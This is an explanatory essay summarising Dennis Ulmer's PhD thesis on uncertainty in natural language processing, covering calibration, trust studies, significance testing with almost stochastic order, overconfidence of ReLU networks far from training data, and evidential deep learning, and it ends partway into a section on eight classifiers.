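# Dennis Ulmer's PhD thesis "On Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing"

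## What does the thesis study, and why should a model report its uncertainty?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translating it, sorting it into categories and answering questions. Most current NLP systems are neural networks, functions with millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that training fits to example text. Such a network produces an output for every input, even one quite unlike its training text. Uncertainty quantification methods attach a number or a set of possible answers to a prediction to show how far a user can rely on it. Researchers had worked on such methods for images and tables well before NLP researchers took much interest.

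In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) asks what uncertainty means when machines process language, and how to measure and reduce it. He wrote this PhD thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, advised by Christian Hardmeier and co-advised by Jes Frellsen of the Technical University of Denmark. The thesis is dated 14 June 2024, and the university awarded the degree on 27 September. According to his home page, Ulmer became a postdoctoral researcher with Ivan Titov at the University of Amsterdam that November. He was still listed there a year later in *Computational Linguistics Seminar, Dennis Ulmer* (2025), a talk notice from ILLC, a research institute of the university.

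Seven papers from 2021 to 2024 make up the core of the thesis. Two concern the conduct and comparison of experiments, and two more examine text classifiers. Another surveys a family of uncertainty methods. The last two deal with generated text: one gives statistical guarantees for the choice of the next word, and the other estimates confidence in language models that outsiders can observe only through their output. Four research questions tie them together:

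1. What is uncertainty in NLP?
2. How can the design of experiments reduce and quantify it?
3. How do a model's inductive biases (the assumptions built into its architecture and training) affect uncertainty estimates?
4. How can researchers meet the special difficulties that language poses?

### Uncertainty in language and in models

The first part of Ulmer's three-part answer to the first question concerns language itself. The sentence "I saw her duck" has two grammatical analyses, one in which the duck is a bird that belongs to her and one in which she is ducking. Single words can also be ambiguous. "School" means a building in "walk to the school" and an administration in "talk to the school". A speaker can also word the same meaning in many ways. When a language model spreads its probability over a dozen possible next words, they may all be good ways of continuing the same answer, in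 which case the spread doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

A finite set of training examples does not determine a single statistical model. Many parameter settings fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions on inputs the examples did not cover. Scarce data makes this worse, and data is scarce for most of the world's 7,000-odd languages. Some languages only appear to be exceptions. The second-largest Wikipedia is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, but a bot wrote about 99.6 per cent of its articles.

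Finally, uncertainty is a tool for communication. Someone who says "This may be the best dessert I have ever had" marks the claim as unsettled, and a statistician does something similar by reporting a range instead of a single value. In Ulmer's account, the three parts share a lack of knowledge about which of several competing states of the world is the true one. This definition is broad, and he concedes that the concept is perhaps vague. He also acknowledges that almost all the methods he discusses quantify uncertainty statistically, not linguistically.

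### Putting a number on it

A classifier first computes a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them usually serves as the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer being correct. Predictive entropy uses the whole list and measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

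H = −Σ_k p(k) log p(k)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. The three probabilities above have an entropy of about 1.2 bits. The maximum for three answers is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one answer has all the probability.

Nothing so far makes a confidence of 0.67 mean that the answer is right 67 per cent of the time. That match between confidence and accuracy is calibration, and standard training does not aim at it: the usual objective only rewards raising the probability of the correct answer. Several studies that Ulmer cites found that neural networks tend towards overconfidence. The common yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the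 number n_m of predictions in its group:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the first group and by 0 in the second. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores are useful. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On a yes-or-no task where half the answers are "yes", a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 will be right half the time. Its ECE is then zero, but its scores cannot separate good answers from bad ones. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is a measure on which the true probabilities get the best score.

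Calibration treats a probability as a frequency: out of so many answers like this one, how many are right? Ulmer also draws on Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that data can revise. His running example is a coin that shows heads twice in five flips. The plain frequency estimate for heads is 0.4. A Bayesian who starts out with a strong belief that the coin favours heads ends up at 0.49, and with more flips the starting belief counts for less and less. For a neural network, the Bayesian approach means keeping a whole distribution over parameter settings θ, given the data D, and averaging their predictions for an input x:

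p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The two factors inside the integral correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. The first represents data (aleatoric) uncertainty, where ambiguity or noise can leave the answer open even with the parameters fixed. The second represents model (epistemic) uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which parameters are right. More data reduces model uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce data uncertainty if it is of the same kind.

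The integral is out of reach for a real network, so practitioners approximate it. One way is an ensemble, several separately trained models whose predictions they combine. The entropy of the averaged prediction gives the total uncertainty, and the average of the members' own entropies gives the data uncertainty. The difference between the two is the model uncertainty. Two small cases with two members and two possible answers show how this works:

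| Predictions of the two members | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the total entropy is the same. In the top row, each member gives one class a fairly high probability, but the members favor different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the bottom row, every member gives both classes about equal probability. More training examples might resolve the first case, but the second probably needs more context from the user.

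The two kinds of uncertainty don't separate as cleanly in practice as they do in the arithmetic. Clearer instructions to annotators can remove some of the noise that looked irreducible, and Ulmer agrees with Baan and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 to treat the two kinds as ends of a spectrum. The estimate of model uncertainty also depends on disagreement among the members. If they all make the same mistake, the estimate is close to zero. Classifiers can indeed stay confident on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data.

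### The case for reporting it

Ulmer complains that much research in this area covers the uses of uncertainty scores only superficially or not at all. His own list includes safety, trust, fairness, efficiency and interpretability.

Safety is the most direct reason for a model to report its uncertainty. Hospitals might use a model that reads patients' text and decides who needs help first. If the model reports low confidence, a member of staff can check the case; if it is wrong and confident, an urgent patient may wait. In the ECE example, 60 of the 200 predictions are wrong, an error rate of 30 per cent. If the 100 predictions with confidence 0.6 are passed to a person, the error rate among the rest drops to 20 per cent. The scores therefore rank the predictions well enough for this rule to help, but anyone who took the remaining predictions' confidence of 0.9 literally would expect an error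 rate of 10 per cent, half the actual rate.

The fairness argument uses an example from translation. The English sentence "the doctor is here" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation must use either "el doctor" or "la doctora". Translation systems tend to use whichever form was more common in their training text, which is likely to be the masculine one. If the system exposed the ambiguity, the user could choose. But a model that has absorbed the imbalance may give "el doctor" a probability of 0.95, and the resulting low entropy would not alert the user. Reporting uncertainty therefore helps only if the uncertainty estimate is free of the bias it should reveal. The argument seems stronger for a related case that Ulmer mentions, groups of people who are rare in the training data, because a good estimate of model uncertainty could flag the lack of similar examples.

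Uncertainty estimates can make a model more efficient by directing computation to where it is needed. A network that is already confident in its prediction can skip its remaining layers, and a hard input can trigger extra computation. Ulmer's example is a classifier for lions and tigers that is given a liger, a cross between the two. Of the five reasons, Ulmer discusses interpretability most briefly. Unreasonably high or low confidence gives researchers another way to study a model whose workings they cannot read directly.

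### Trust, and what people do with a score

Ulmer uses an account of trust by Jacovi and colleagues from 2021. In that account, one person trusts another if they believe the other will act in their interest and they accept being vulnerable to the other's actions. Software has no intentions, so Jacovi and colleagues replace the belief about intentions with an explicit contract, a stated property that the system should uphold, such as robustness or equal treatment of certain groups. They call an AI model trustworthy if it can maintain the contract.

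Trust in a model can be intrinsic or extrinsic. People gain intrinsic trust by following the model's decision process and finding that it matches their expectations, which is feasible for a small decision tree but very hard for a large neural network. Extrinsic trust comes from outward signs, such as a consistent record of good performance. Ulmer treats uncertainty quantification as a source of extrinsic trust. For example, a developer could publish a model's calibration on named datasets, which would serve as a contract that others can check.

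This explains trustworthiness well, which is a property of the model. Whether people then trust the model to the right degree, and make better decisions as a result, is an empirical question, and the user studies Ulmer summarises have mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but did not necessarily improve their decisions. Kim and colleagues (2024) did find a gain in accuracy in a study with large language models. More surprisingly, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that displaying confidence scores could improve joint decisions even when the scores were not calibrated.

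Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) measured trust by having participants bet money on a model's answers to questions. When the displayed confidence was misleading, participants bet more cautiously, earned less, and lost trust in the system. Ulmer describes this trust as hard to recover.

The last two results need not contradict each other. A distorted score might help people use a system better on the task in front of them and still make them trust it less once they notice the errors. The studies do cast doubt on the simple story in which better calibration leads to better trust and then to better decisions. Ulmer cautions that trust is notoriously hard to isolate in experiments.

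Communication is part of the difficulty, because people differ in how well they handle numbers and cognitive biases affect how they interpret probabilities. Ulmer endorses advice from Bhatt and colleagues (2021) to tailor uncertainty measures to their users and test them with those users, and he thinks the best format for language applications is still underexplored. Verbalised uncertainty, in which a language model states its confidence as part of its output, seems a natural choice, but the models of the time mostly used a few confident expressions. He hopes for models that draw on the much richer ways in which people hedge.

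### Objections, products and law

The concluding chapter opens with a court case. In 2023 a federal judge in New York found that lawyers suing the airline Avianca had cited six decisions that appeared to be bogus. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to find precedents, and one of them had checked a citation by asking ChatGPT whether the case was real and received the answer yes.

Ulmer then considers two objections to his own field. The first is that models may already work so well that nobody needs uncertainty scores. He answers that the space of possible inputs is endless, while training text is finite and unevenly spread across languages, so more training cannot guarantee sound behaviour everywhere. Models have improved a lot since he wrote this in 2024, but his answer doesn't really depend on how often they fail, because a user of a system that gets one answer in a hundred wrong still wants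 to know which one it is. The second objection is that scores will become reliable by themselves as models grow. Ulmer grants that there is some evidence of better calibration with more data, but he suspects that the gain is mostly on common kinds of input.

Another objection is that smarter models will learn to admit ignorance. Ulmer replies that developers would first need to know when a model should do so. He doubts that the model can tell them, since "models do not always know when they do not know", and he considers comprehensive checking by people or programs infeasible. This looks like his weakest reply, because developers do not have to check everything. He cites work that trains models to express uncertainty on questions they got wrong, and the small second model he built to predict a language model's accuracy also learns from automatically graded answers. His argument is stronger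 for rare and unfamiliar requests, for which nobody has graded examples, but his own method has the same problem there.

The strongest objection is that current uncertainty scores are too unreliable to be useful. Ulmer says this is not entirely unfair. He points to conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, and suggests that even somewhat deficient guarantees may be better than no scores. The betting study is evidence against that suggestion, at least for scores that actively mislead, because its participants ended up with less money and less trust. The thesis doesn't settle how bad a score can be before it does more harm than good.

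When the thesis was written, none of the large commercial language models offered users any uncertainty quantification. OpenAI's programming interface did expose the probabilities of individual tokens (words or pieces of words), but not as confidence scores. Ulmer speculates that customers may not have asked for uncertainty quantification, or that companies may have feared the legal and public-relations consequences of showing high confidence in a wrong answer.

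Regulation could change those incentives. The European Union's AI Act, as Ulmer describes it in mid-2024, sorts applications into four tiers of risk. It bans some, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses in areas like medicine, education and law enforcement under strict conditions. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Ulmer argues that uncertainty scores could help developers comply by flagging abnormal inputs and deferring decisions to a human overseer, and that the Act may therefore create demand for methods with stronger guarantees. This link is his inference, since the passage he quotes requires oversight but does not mention confidence scores. For the United States, he could cite only pending policies and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and he quotes only a general call in the order to mitigate the technology's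 risks.

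## How does the thesis deal with uncertainty in experimental results?

A new model that scores two points above an old one may be better, or it may have had a lucky training run. Chapter 3 of the thesis deals with this kind of uncertainty. Ulmer's central claim is that careful experiments make findings less uncertain and also supply data for modelling uncertainty.

The first half of the chapter builds on *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022), which gathered advice from many papers into one set of guidelines. In that paper, an experiment is replicable if someone with the same data, code and tools can rerun it and get the same results within a small margin, without guessing any details. It is reproducible if a reader of the publication can study the same question independently and find the same pattern, even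 if the exact numbers differ. Fields differ in how they use these terms. The difference between the two matters here because a replicable result can still be a fluke. Training involves random choices, which a number called the random seed fixes, so a seed that happened to give a high score will give it again.

Some of the guidelines directly concern uncertainty, such as the one to publish every annotator's label and not only the majority vote. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the label "toxic" hides the disagreement, but a model trained on the individual labels can learn that the case is close. The usual way of building datasets discards this data uncertainty.

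Researchers should also report how they searched for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), including the ranges, the number of trials and the final values. A model tuned with 200 settings has had more chances of a high score than a baseline tuned with five.

The guidelines then recommend several training runs with different seeds, a mean and standard deviation, and either a significance test or a Bayesian analysis. To check whether they have enough runs, researchers can artificially raise all their scores and repeatedly test resampled versions of the raised scores against the originals. If the test rarely detects the improvement, they need more runs.

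### Almost stochastic order

Even with thousands of runs, it may not be obvious which method is better. Ulmer borrows an example from Dror and colleagues (2019), who compared two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training) on the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The runs differed in their seeds and hyperparameters.

| Accuracy | Adam (3,898 runs) | RMSprop (1,822 runs) |
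|---|---|---|
| Mean | .9224 | .9190 |
| Median | .9319 | .9349 |
| Lowest | .1746 | .1420 |
| Highest | .9556 | .9573 |

Adam has the better mean and the better worst run, while RMSprop has the better median and the better best run.

A conventional significance test reduces experimental results to one statistic, often the difference in means. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one under the null hypothesis that the new method is no better than the old one. Almost stochastic order (ASO) instead compares the whole distributions of scores. Dror and colleagues brought it to NLP from work by the statistician Eustasio del Barrio and colleagues. *deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) reimplements ASO in an open-source Python package, which also includes tools for choosing a sample size and more familiar significance tests.

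The test starts from the cumulative distribution functions F(x) and G(x), the shares of method A's and method B's scores that are at or below x. A is strictly better in stochastic order if F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. This means that A's score must be at least as good as B's at every rank, from the worst through the median to the best. Neither Adam nor RMSprop meets this condition. According to *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018), no statistical test can guarantee strict order, which is why statisticians have turned to relaxed versions.

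ASO relaxes the condition by measuring how badly the data violate it. The inverse function F⁻¹(t) gives the score at position t in A's ranking, where t runs from 0 to 1. The violation ratio is

ε = ∫_V (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt

where V contains the positions at which A scores lower than B. Suppose A's five runs score 70, 74, 78, 80 and 83, and B's score 71, 72, 74, 76 and 77. A loses by 1 at the lowest rank and wins by 2, 4, 4 and 6 at the others. The ratio is 1 / (1 + 4 + 16 + 16 + 36), or about 0.014. A ratio of 0 means that A is strictly better, 1 that B is, and 0.5 that neither is ahead. Because of the squares, a few disastrous runs can outweigh many narrow wins.

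Five runs are a small sample, so the test does not take the ratio at face value. It draws new samples from the observed scores many times (bootstrapping), estimates from them how much the ratio varies, and computes an upper bound:

ε_min = ε − √((n + m) / (nm)) × σ̂ × Φ⁻¹(α)

Here n and m are the numbers of runs, σ̂ is the bootstrap estimate of the variation, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At the usual α of 0.05, Φ⁻¹(α) is about −1.64, so the last term raises the bound above ε. Increasing the runs per method from five to ten divides that term by about 1.41. If ε_min falls below a threshold τ, the researcher declares A better.

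Ulmer recommends a threshold of 0.2, which he chose from simulations. This value is still a convention, and in his own later experiments on confidence scores he used 0.35, with α at 0.1. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that one fixed threshold may not give a consistent ranking when researchers compare many models in pairs. It proposes a relative test without a threshold, which ranks models by their violation ratio against all the others and treats the lowest as best.

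### False alarms and missed differences

Ulmer and colleagues simulated scores from known distributions to see how often ASO errs. To count false positives, they drew both sets of scores from the same distribution, so any declared winner was a mistake. To count missed differences, they drew the sets from two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.5 and means 0.5 apart. The table compares ASO at a threshold of 0.2 with Student's t-test, a standard test of means, at a p-value threshold of 0.05.

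| Runs per method | False positives, ASO | False positives, t-test | Missed, ASO | Missed, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 86.8% | 83.6% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 84.8% | 73.2% |

(The thesis prints 0.6 per cent for the first entry, but this looks like a slip, since the 2022 paper has 6.0 and the neighbouring values fit it.)

Ulmer concludes that ASO does at least as well as the other tests in every scenario. That seems right for larger samples. With 15 or 20 runs, ASO had fewer false positives than each of the other five tests on all four distributions he tried. With five runs, which is closer to what many researchers can manage, the t-test had fewer false positives than ASO on three of the four.

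The drawback is that ASO is less likely to detect real improvements. Two normal distributions with the same spread and different means are strictly ordered, so a perfect test would always find the better one. ASO misses it mostly because it bases its decision on the upper bound of the ratio rather than the ratio itself. ASO fell much further behind other tests on a two-peaked distribution. With 20 runs, it missed 85 per cent of the differences, while a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the scores between the two methods, missed only 20 per cent.

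Ulmer prefers a cautious test because false claims of improvement misdirect later research. This is reasonable, but it makes a negative ASO result from a few runs very weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

### Three language models on trivia questions

Most people who compare large language models can't train each model several times, since they can only download one finished copy of each. In his case study, Ulmer instead tries other sources of variation. He gave MPT, Mistral and OLMo, three open models with about seven billion parameters each, questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, along with ten worked examples. He counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a fixed threshold.

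He then varied the prompt wording, the worked examples and the generation settings, which control how a model picks each next word. In the "mix" condition, he drew all three at random for every question and had each model answer five times. The table gives accuracy, with standard deviations where there were several runs.

| Model | Single run | Prompts | Examples | Generation settings | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
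| MPT | .49 | .51 ± .01 | .51 ± .01 | .02 ± .02 | .30 ± .02 |
| Mistral | .37 | .40 ± .04 | .43 ± .04 | .15 ± .09 | .33 ± .03 |
| OLMo | .51 | .57 ± .04 | .59 ± .03 | .17 ± .02 | .40 ± .03 |

OLMo comes first in every column, and its lead is significant under ASO in the prompt, example and mix conditions. Ulmer remarks that the order of the models largely agrees across conditions, but second place changes. MPT beats Mistral by 12 points in the single run and trails it by 3 in the mix. Three points is about one standard deviation, so Mistral's lead there is uncertain, but a reader who saw only the single run could not have known that MPT's large lead depended on the settings.

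The table gives MPT an average score of .02 across generation settings, which looks too low. Ulmer lists the models' default method among the settings he tried, and MPT had scored .49 with it. That score alone should raise an average over four or five settings to at least about .10. He attributes the low scores to a noticeable degradation under other settings and does not discuss the discrepancy.

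He also tried a method that needs no further model runs. He resampled the questions from the single run, computed an accuracy for each resample, and applied ASO to these accuracies. OLMo's two-point lead over MPT was then significant. This use of the test seems doubtful, because a researcher can draw as many resamples as they like and each one shrinks the correction term in ε_min. With enough resamples, almost any difference would be significant.

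Ulmer regards the mix as the clearest picture of the models, and his reason sounds paradoxical: more randomness in the experiment gives a better estimate of performance. The idea comes from Bouthillier and colleagues, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). If k runs each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / k

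More runs shrink only the second term. Runs that share a data split or a prompt are all affected by its quirks, which makes their correlation ρ large. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the average still has 55 per cent of the variance of a single run; with a correlation of 0.1, it has 19 per cent. Varying more things between runs may spread out the individual scores, but it brings their average closer to the performance one wants to know. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only a network's initial weights helped little, while varying everything except the hyperparameter search helped a great deal.

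For a language model, we then want to know the expected score over all the prompts, examples and settings that people might reasonably use. A single run covers only one combination of these. Even a mix of runs across them leaves out variation in training, because the weights stay fixed. It can therefore show that this copy of OLMo beats this copy of MPT, but not that OLMo's training recipe is better.

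### Objections to significance testing

Ulmer is fairly open about the weaknesses of the tests he promotes. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Tests can be unreliable on small samples, and on very large ones they flag differences too small to matter, which is a reason to report effect size as well. Wasserstein and colleagues (2019) object to splitting results into "significant" and "not significant" because it favours the publication of positive results, and would report the p-value as a continuous number instead. The same criticism applies to ASO's threshold, although researchers can report ε_min itself.

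Ulmer finds Bayesian analysis an attractive alternative, which yields a probability distribution over the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two models' accuracies. However, he cautions that users must specify a statistical model and prior beliefs, and often need simulation methods that take experience to check. This is less of an obstacle when answers are simply right or wrong. For such answers, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a model whose result can be calculated with a formula. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand and a system succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, its estimated success rate is 0.75, with a known distribution around it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also recommend simple Bayesian methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, where they found that the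 usual error bars are far too small.

The cost of repeating training runs is harder to avoid. Ulmer and colleagues cite an estimate of 12 million dollars for training GPT-3 once, so only the richest laboratories can repeat such runs to check whether a result was due to chance. Varying the prompts is much cheaper, but the case study shows that researchers can only use it to answer a narrower question.

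Ulmer's second research question is how experimental design can reduce and quantify uncertainty. He answers that careful data collection reduces noise, keeping several labels per example allows models to learn from disagreement between annotators, and hypothesis tests quantify the uncertainty in results. He adds that researchers should state which factors they held fixed and vary as many of the others as they can. He supports the point about labels with argument and other people's work, since the chapter's own experiments cover only the comparison of scores.

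### Practice since the thesis

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) still criticizes reports that emphasize a single best score without giving its uncertainty.

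The methods have advanced faster. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same question again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. It recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose two models score 49 and 51 per cent on 1,000 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But if one model is right and the other wrong on only 100 of the questions, a paired comparison has a standard error of 1 point, half the gap. ASO sorts each model's scores separately and so discards the pairing, which may partly explain why it gave weaker results in the case study when Ulmer applied it to scores for individual questions.

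In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* drew a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Using data from 22 leading models, the institute found that some pairs may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Anyone claiming that one model is better therefore needs to specify which measure they mean.

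Researchers disagree about why the habit of significance testing spreads so slowly. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for error bars and significance tests, blames a lack of convenient software, much as Ulmer and colleagues did when they released their own library in 2022. The 2022 guidelines also blame incentives, because researchers' careers depend on publications, reviewers often don't require rigour, and every extra detail gives reviewers more to criticise. The guidelines mention a possible remedy, a two-stage review in which reviewers judge the question and the method before they see any results.

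## Do text classifiers become less certain when an input is unfamiliar?

A classifier that sorts a bank's messages into ten topics will also assign one of those topics to a cake recipe. If its confidence dropped on such inputs, the bank could pass them to a person. Flagging inputs that differ from the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and uncertainty scores are one way to attempt it. In chapter 4, Ulmer argues that these scores often fail at this task. He proves a result about a simple type of network, then tests eight models on text in three languages.

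### Far from the training data

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, study networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies ReLU. Once we know which units output zero, everything else in the calculation is linear. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the raw scores for the classes (the logits) are

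f(x) = Vx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a stay the same throughout the region.

Multiplying one feature of an input by larger and larger numbers moves the input along a straight path. The regions are convex, so a path that leaves one can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one and stays there. If V has no zero entries, every logit then goes to plus or minus infinity at a constant rate. The softmax saturates, so its probabilities approach fixed values, as does an uncertainty score computed from them.

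Suppose a classifier has one feature x and two classes with logits 2x and −x. Its confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−3x)), which is 0.953 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident at x = 3 than on any of them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already shown that such networks almost always give high confidence far from their data. Ulmer and Cinà extend the analysis to four uncertainty scores:

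- the largest softmax probability;
- predictive entropy;
- class variance, which measures how much several networks' predicted probabilities differ;
- mutual information, the estimate of model uncertainty that subtracts data uncertainty from the total.

The theorem also covers ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different units randomly switched off. In these cases, every member's matrix must contain no zeros.

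The theorem assumes that the matrix has no zero entries and that the input moves along one axis. Both assumptions are fairly mild. In the two-dimensional example, only about 6.3 per cent of the plotted points had a matrix containing a zero. The score seems to converge under even weaker assumptions, because the logits eventually change at constant rates along any straight path, and the softmax then converges even if some of those rates are zero.

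A bigger restriction is that the theorem describes a limit, while many real features are bounded. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high on a bounded domain. Hein and colleagues used such bounds to train image classifiers that give low confidence far from the training data, with test errors similar to those of standard training.

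### Does a constant score mean a missed input?

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that models meeting their conditions cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. This doesn't follow from the convergence of the uncertainty score alone, because a score that converged to maximum uncertainty would make distant inputs easy to detect.

For a single network, the paper adds the condition that no two entries are equal in the column of V that belongs to the growing feature. One logit then outgrows all the others, and confidence tends to 1. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, so I expect the condition to hold in most cases.

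An ensemble's uncertainty score can converge, as the theorem requires, and still flag an unfamiliar input. Suppose one of two members becomes certain of class A and the other of class B. Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with a total entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is zero, so the estimated model uncertainty is also 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If both members had settled on class A, the score would be zero. The theorem does not determine which outcome occurs, and according to the paper, the final level seems to depend on how much the members disagree. For ensembles, the case against OOD detection therefore rests on experiments.

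The paper's experiment uses the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of artificial points, one for each class. Ulmer and Cinà mapped uncertainty across the plane for a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary ensemble and an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. The first three had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, but the effect was weaker in the anchored ensemble. This fits the idea that disagreement between members can make the uncertainty score more useful on unfamiliar inputs, although a toy problem with two features is weak evidence about larger problems.

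Ulmer says that the proof does not easily extend to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Their attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a text, complicates the argument about steadily growing logits. Their input is also a sequence of vectors for tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no single feature to scale towards infinity. The paper leaves open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use.

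### Separating "evenly split" from "no evidence"

When a classifier gives three classes a probability of one third each, the input may be ambiguous, or it may resemble nothing in the training data. Evidential deep learning, which Ulmer surveyed with Hardmeier and Frellsen in 2023, aims to distinguish these cases. The network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities. One positive number per class, α_k, controls its shape. The average probability of class k is α_k / α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α values, and a larger α_0 concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average.

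With α = (100, 100, 100), the network's output expresses high confidence that the classes are equally likely. With α = (1, 1, 1), every list of class probabilities is equally plausible, so the network has no evidence about the classes. The average probability is one third per class in both cases. The software library *probly* (2026) measures model uncertainty by "vacuity", the number of classes divided by α_0, which is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

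The α values resemble counts. If they start at (1, 1, 1), eight observations of the first class and one of the second raise them to (9, 2, 1), which gives the first class an average probability of 9/12, or 0.75. A network has no such counts for a new sentence, so it must be trained to output large values for familiar inputs and small ones for unfamiliar inputs. Some methods penalise evidence for wrong classes, and others train on examples of unfamiliar data. Ulmer cautions that such examples are often unavailable and cannot represent every kind of unfamiliar input.

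He illustrated the idea with the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. He compared one evidential network with an ensemble of 50 networks and 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. For a flower in the region where *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap, all three methods split most of the probability between those two species. For a point far from all the training examples, the ensemble and dropout still favoured *setosa* and *versicolor*, although with more uncertainty, while the evidential network's distribution was almost flat. At a point in the gap between *setosa* and *versicolor*, the methods favoured different species. These three hand-picked points illustrate how the method is meant to behave but don't measure how often it succeeds.

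Later work has been hard on the method. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what its usual training objectives aim for. For many of them, the ideal output is

α(x) = (1, …, 1) + ν p(x)

where p(x) contains the true class probabilities and ν is a constant that depends on the training settings. If ν is 100 and the true probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the target is (91, 6, 6), whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a million. Model uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates, but this target stays put. In experiments on real data, the estimate indeed remained almost constant while the training set grew and accuracy rose.

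The method may still be useful for OOD detection. Shen and colleagues note that training pushes α_0 up on familiar inputs, so a low value can signal an unfamiliar one even if α_0 doesn't measure how much the network has learned. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. Shen and colleagues got better results by training several networks on different subsets of the data and then training one network to imitate them all. This restores a meaningful notion of model uncertainty but requires much of the training computation that the evidential approach was supposed to avoid.

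Researchers still disagree about whether to use the method. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that it is unsuitable for properly quantifying model uncertainty, whereas *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses it as a practical heuristic. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a separate problem in training. When the network assigns zero evidence to an example, the gradients vanish, so the network cannot learn from the examples it most needs.

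### Eight models and three languages

The ReLU proof does not cover modern text models, so Ulmer turns to experiments on eight models from *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022). Five are LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, which the researchers trained from scratch. The other three start from BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, and are trained further on the task (fine-tuned). The models use different uncertainty methods, including dropout, ensembling and, in DDU BERT, an estimate of how common an input's internal representation was in the training data.

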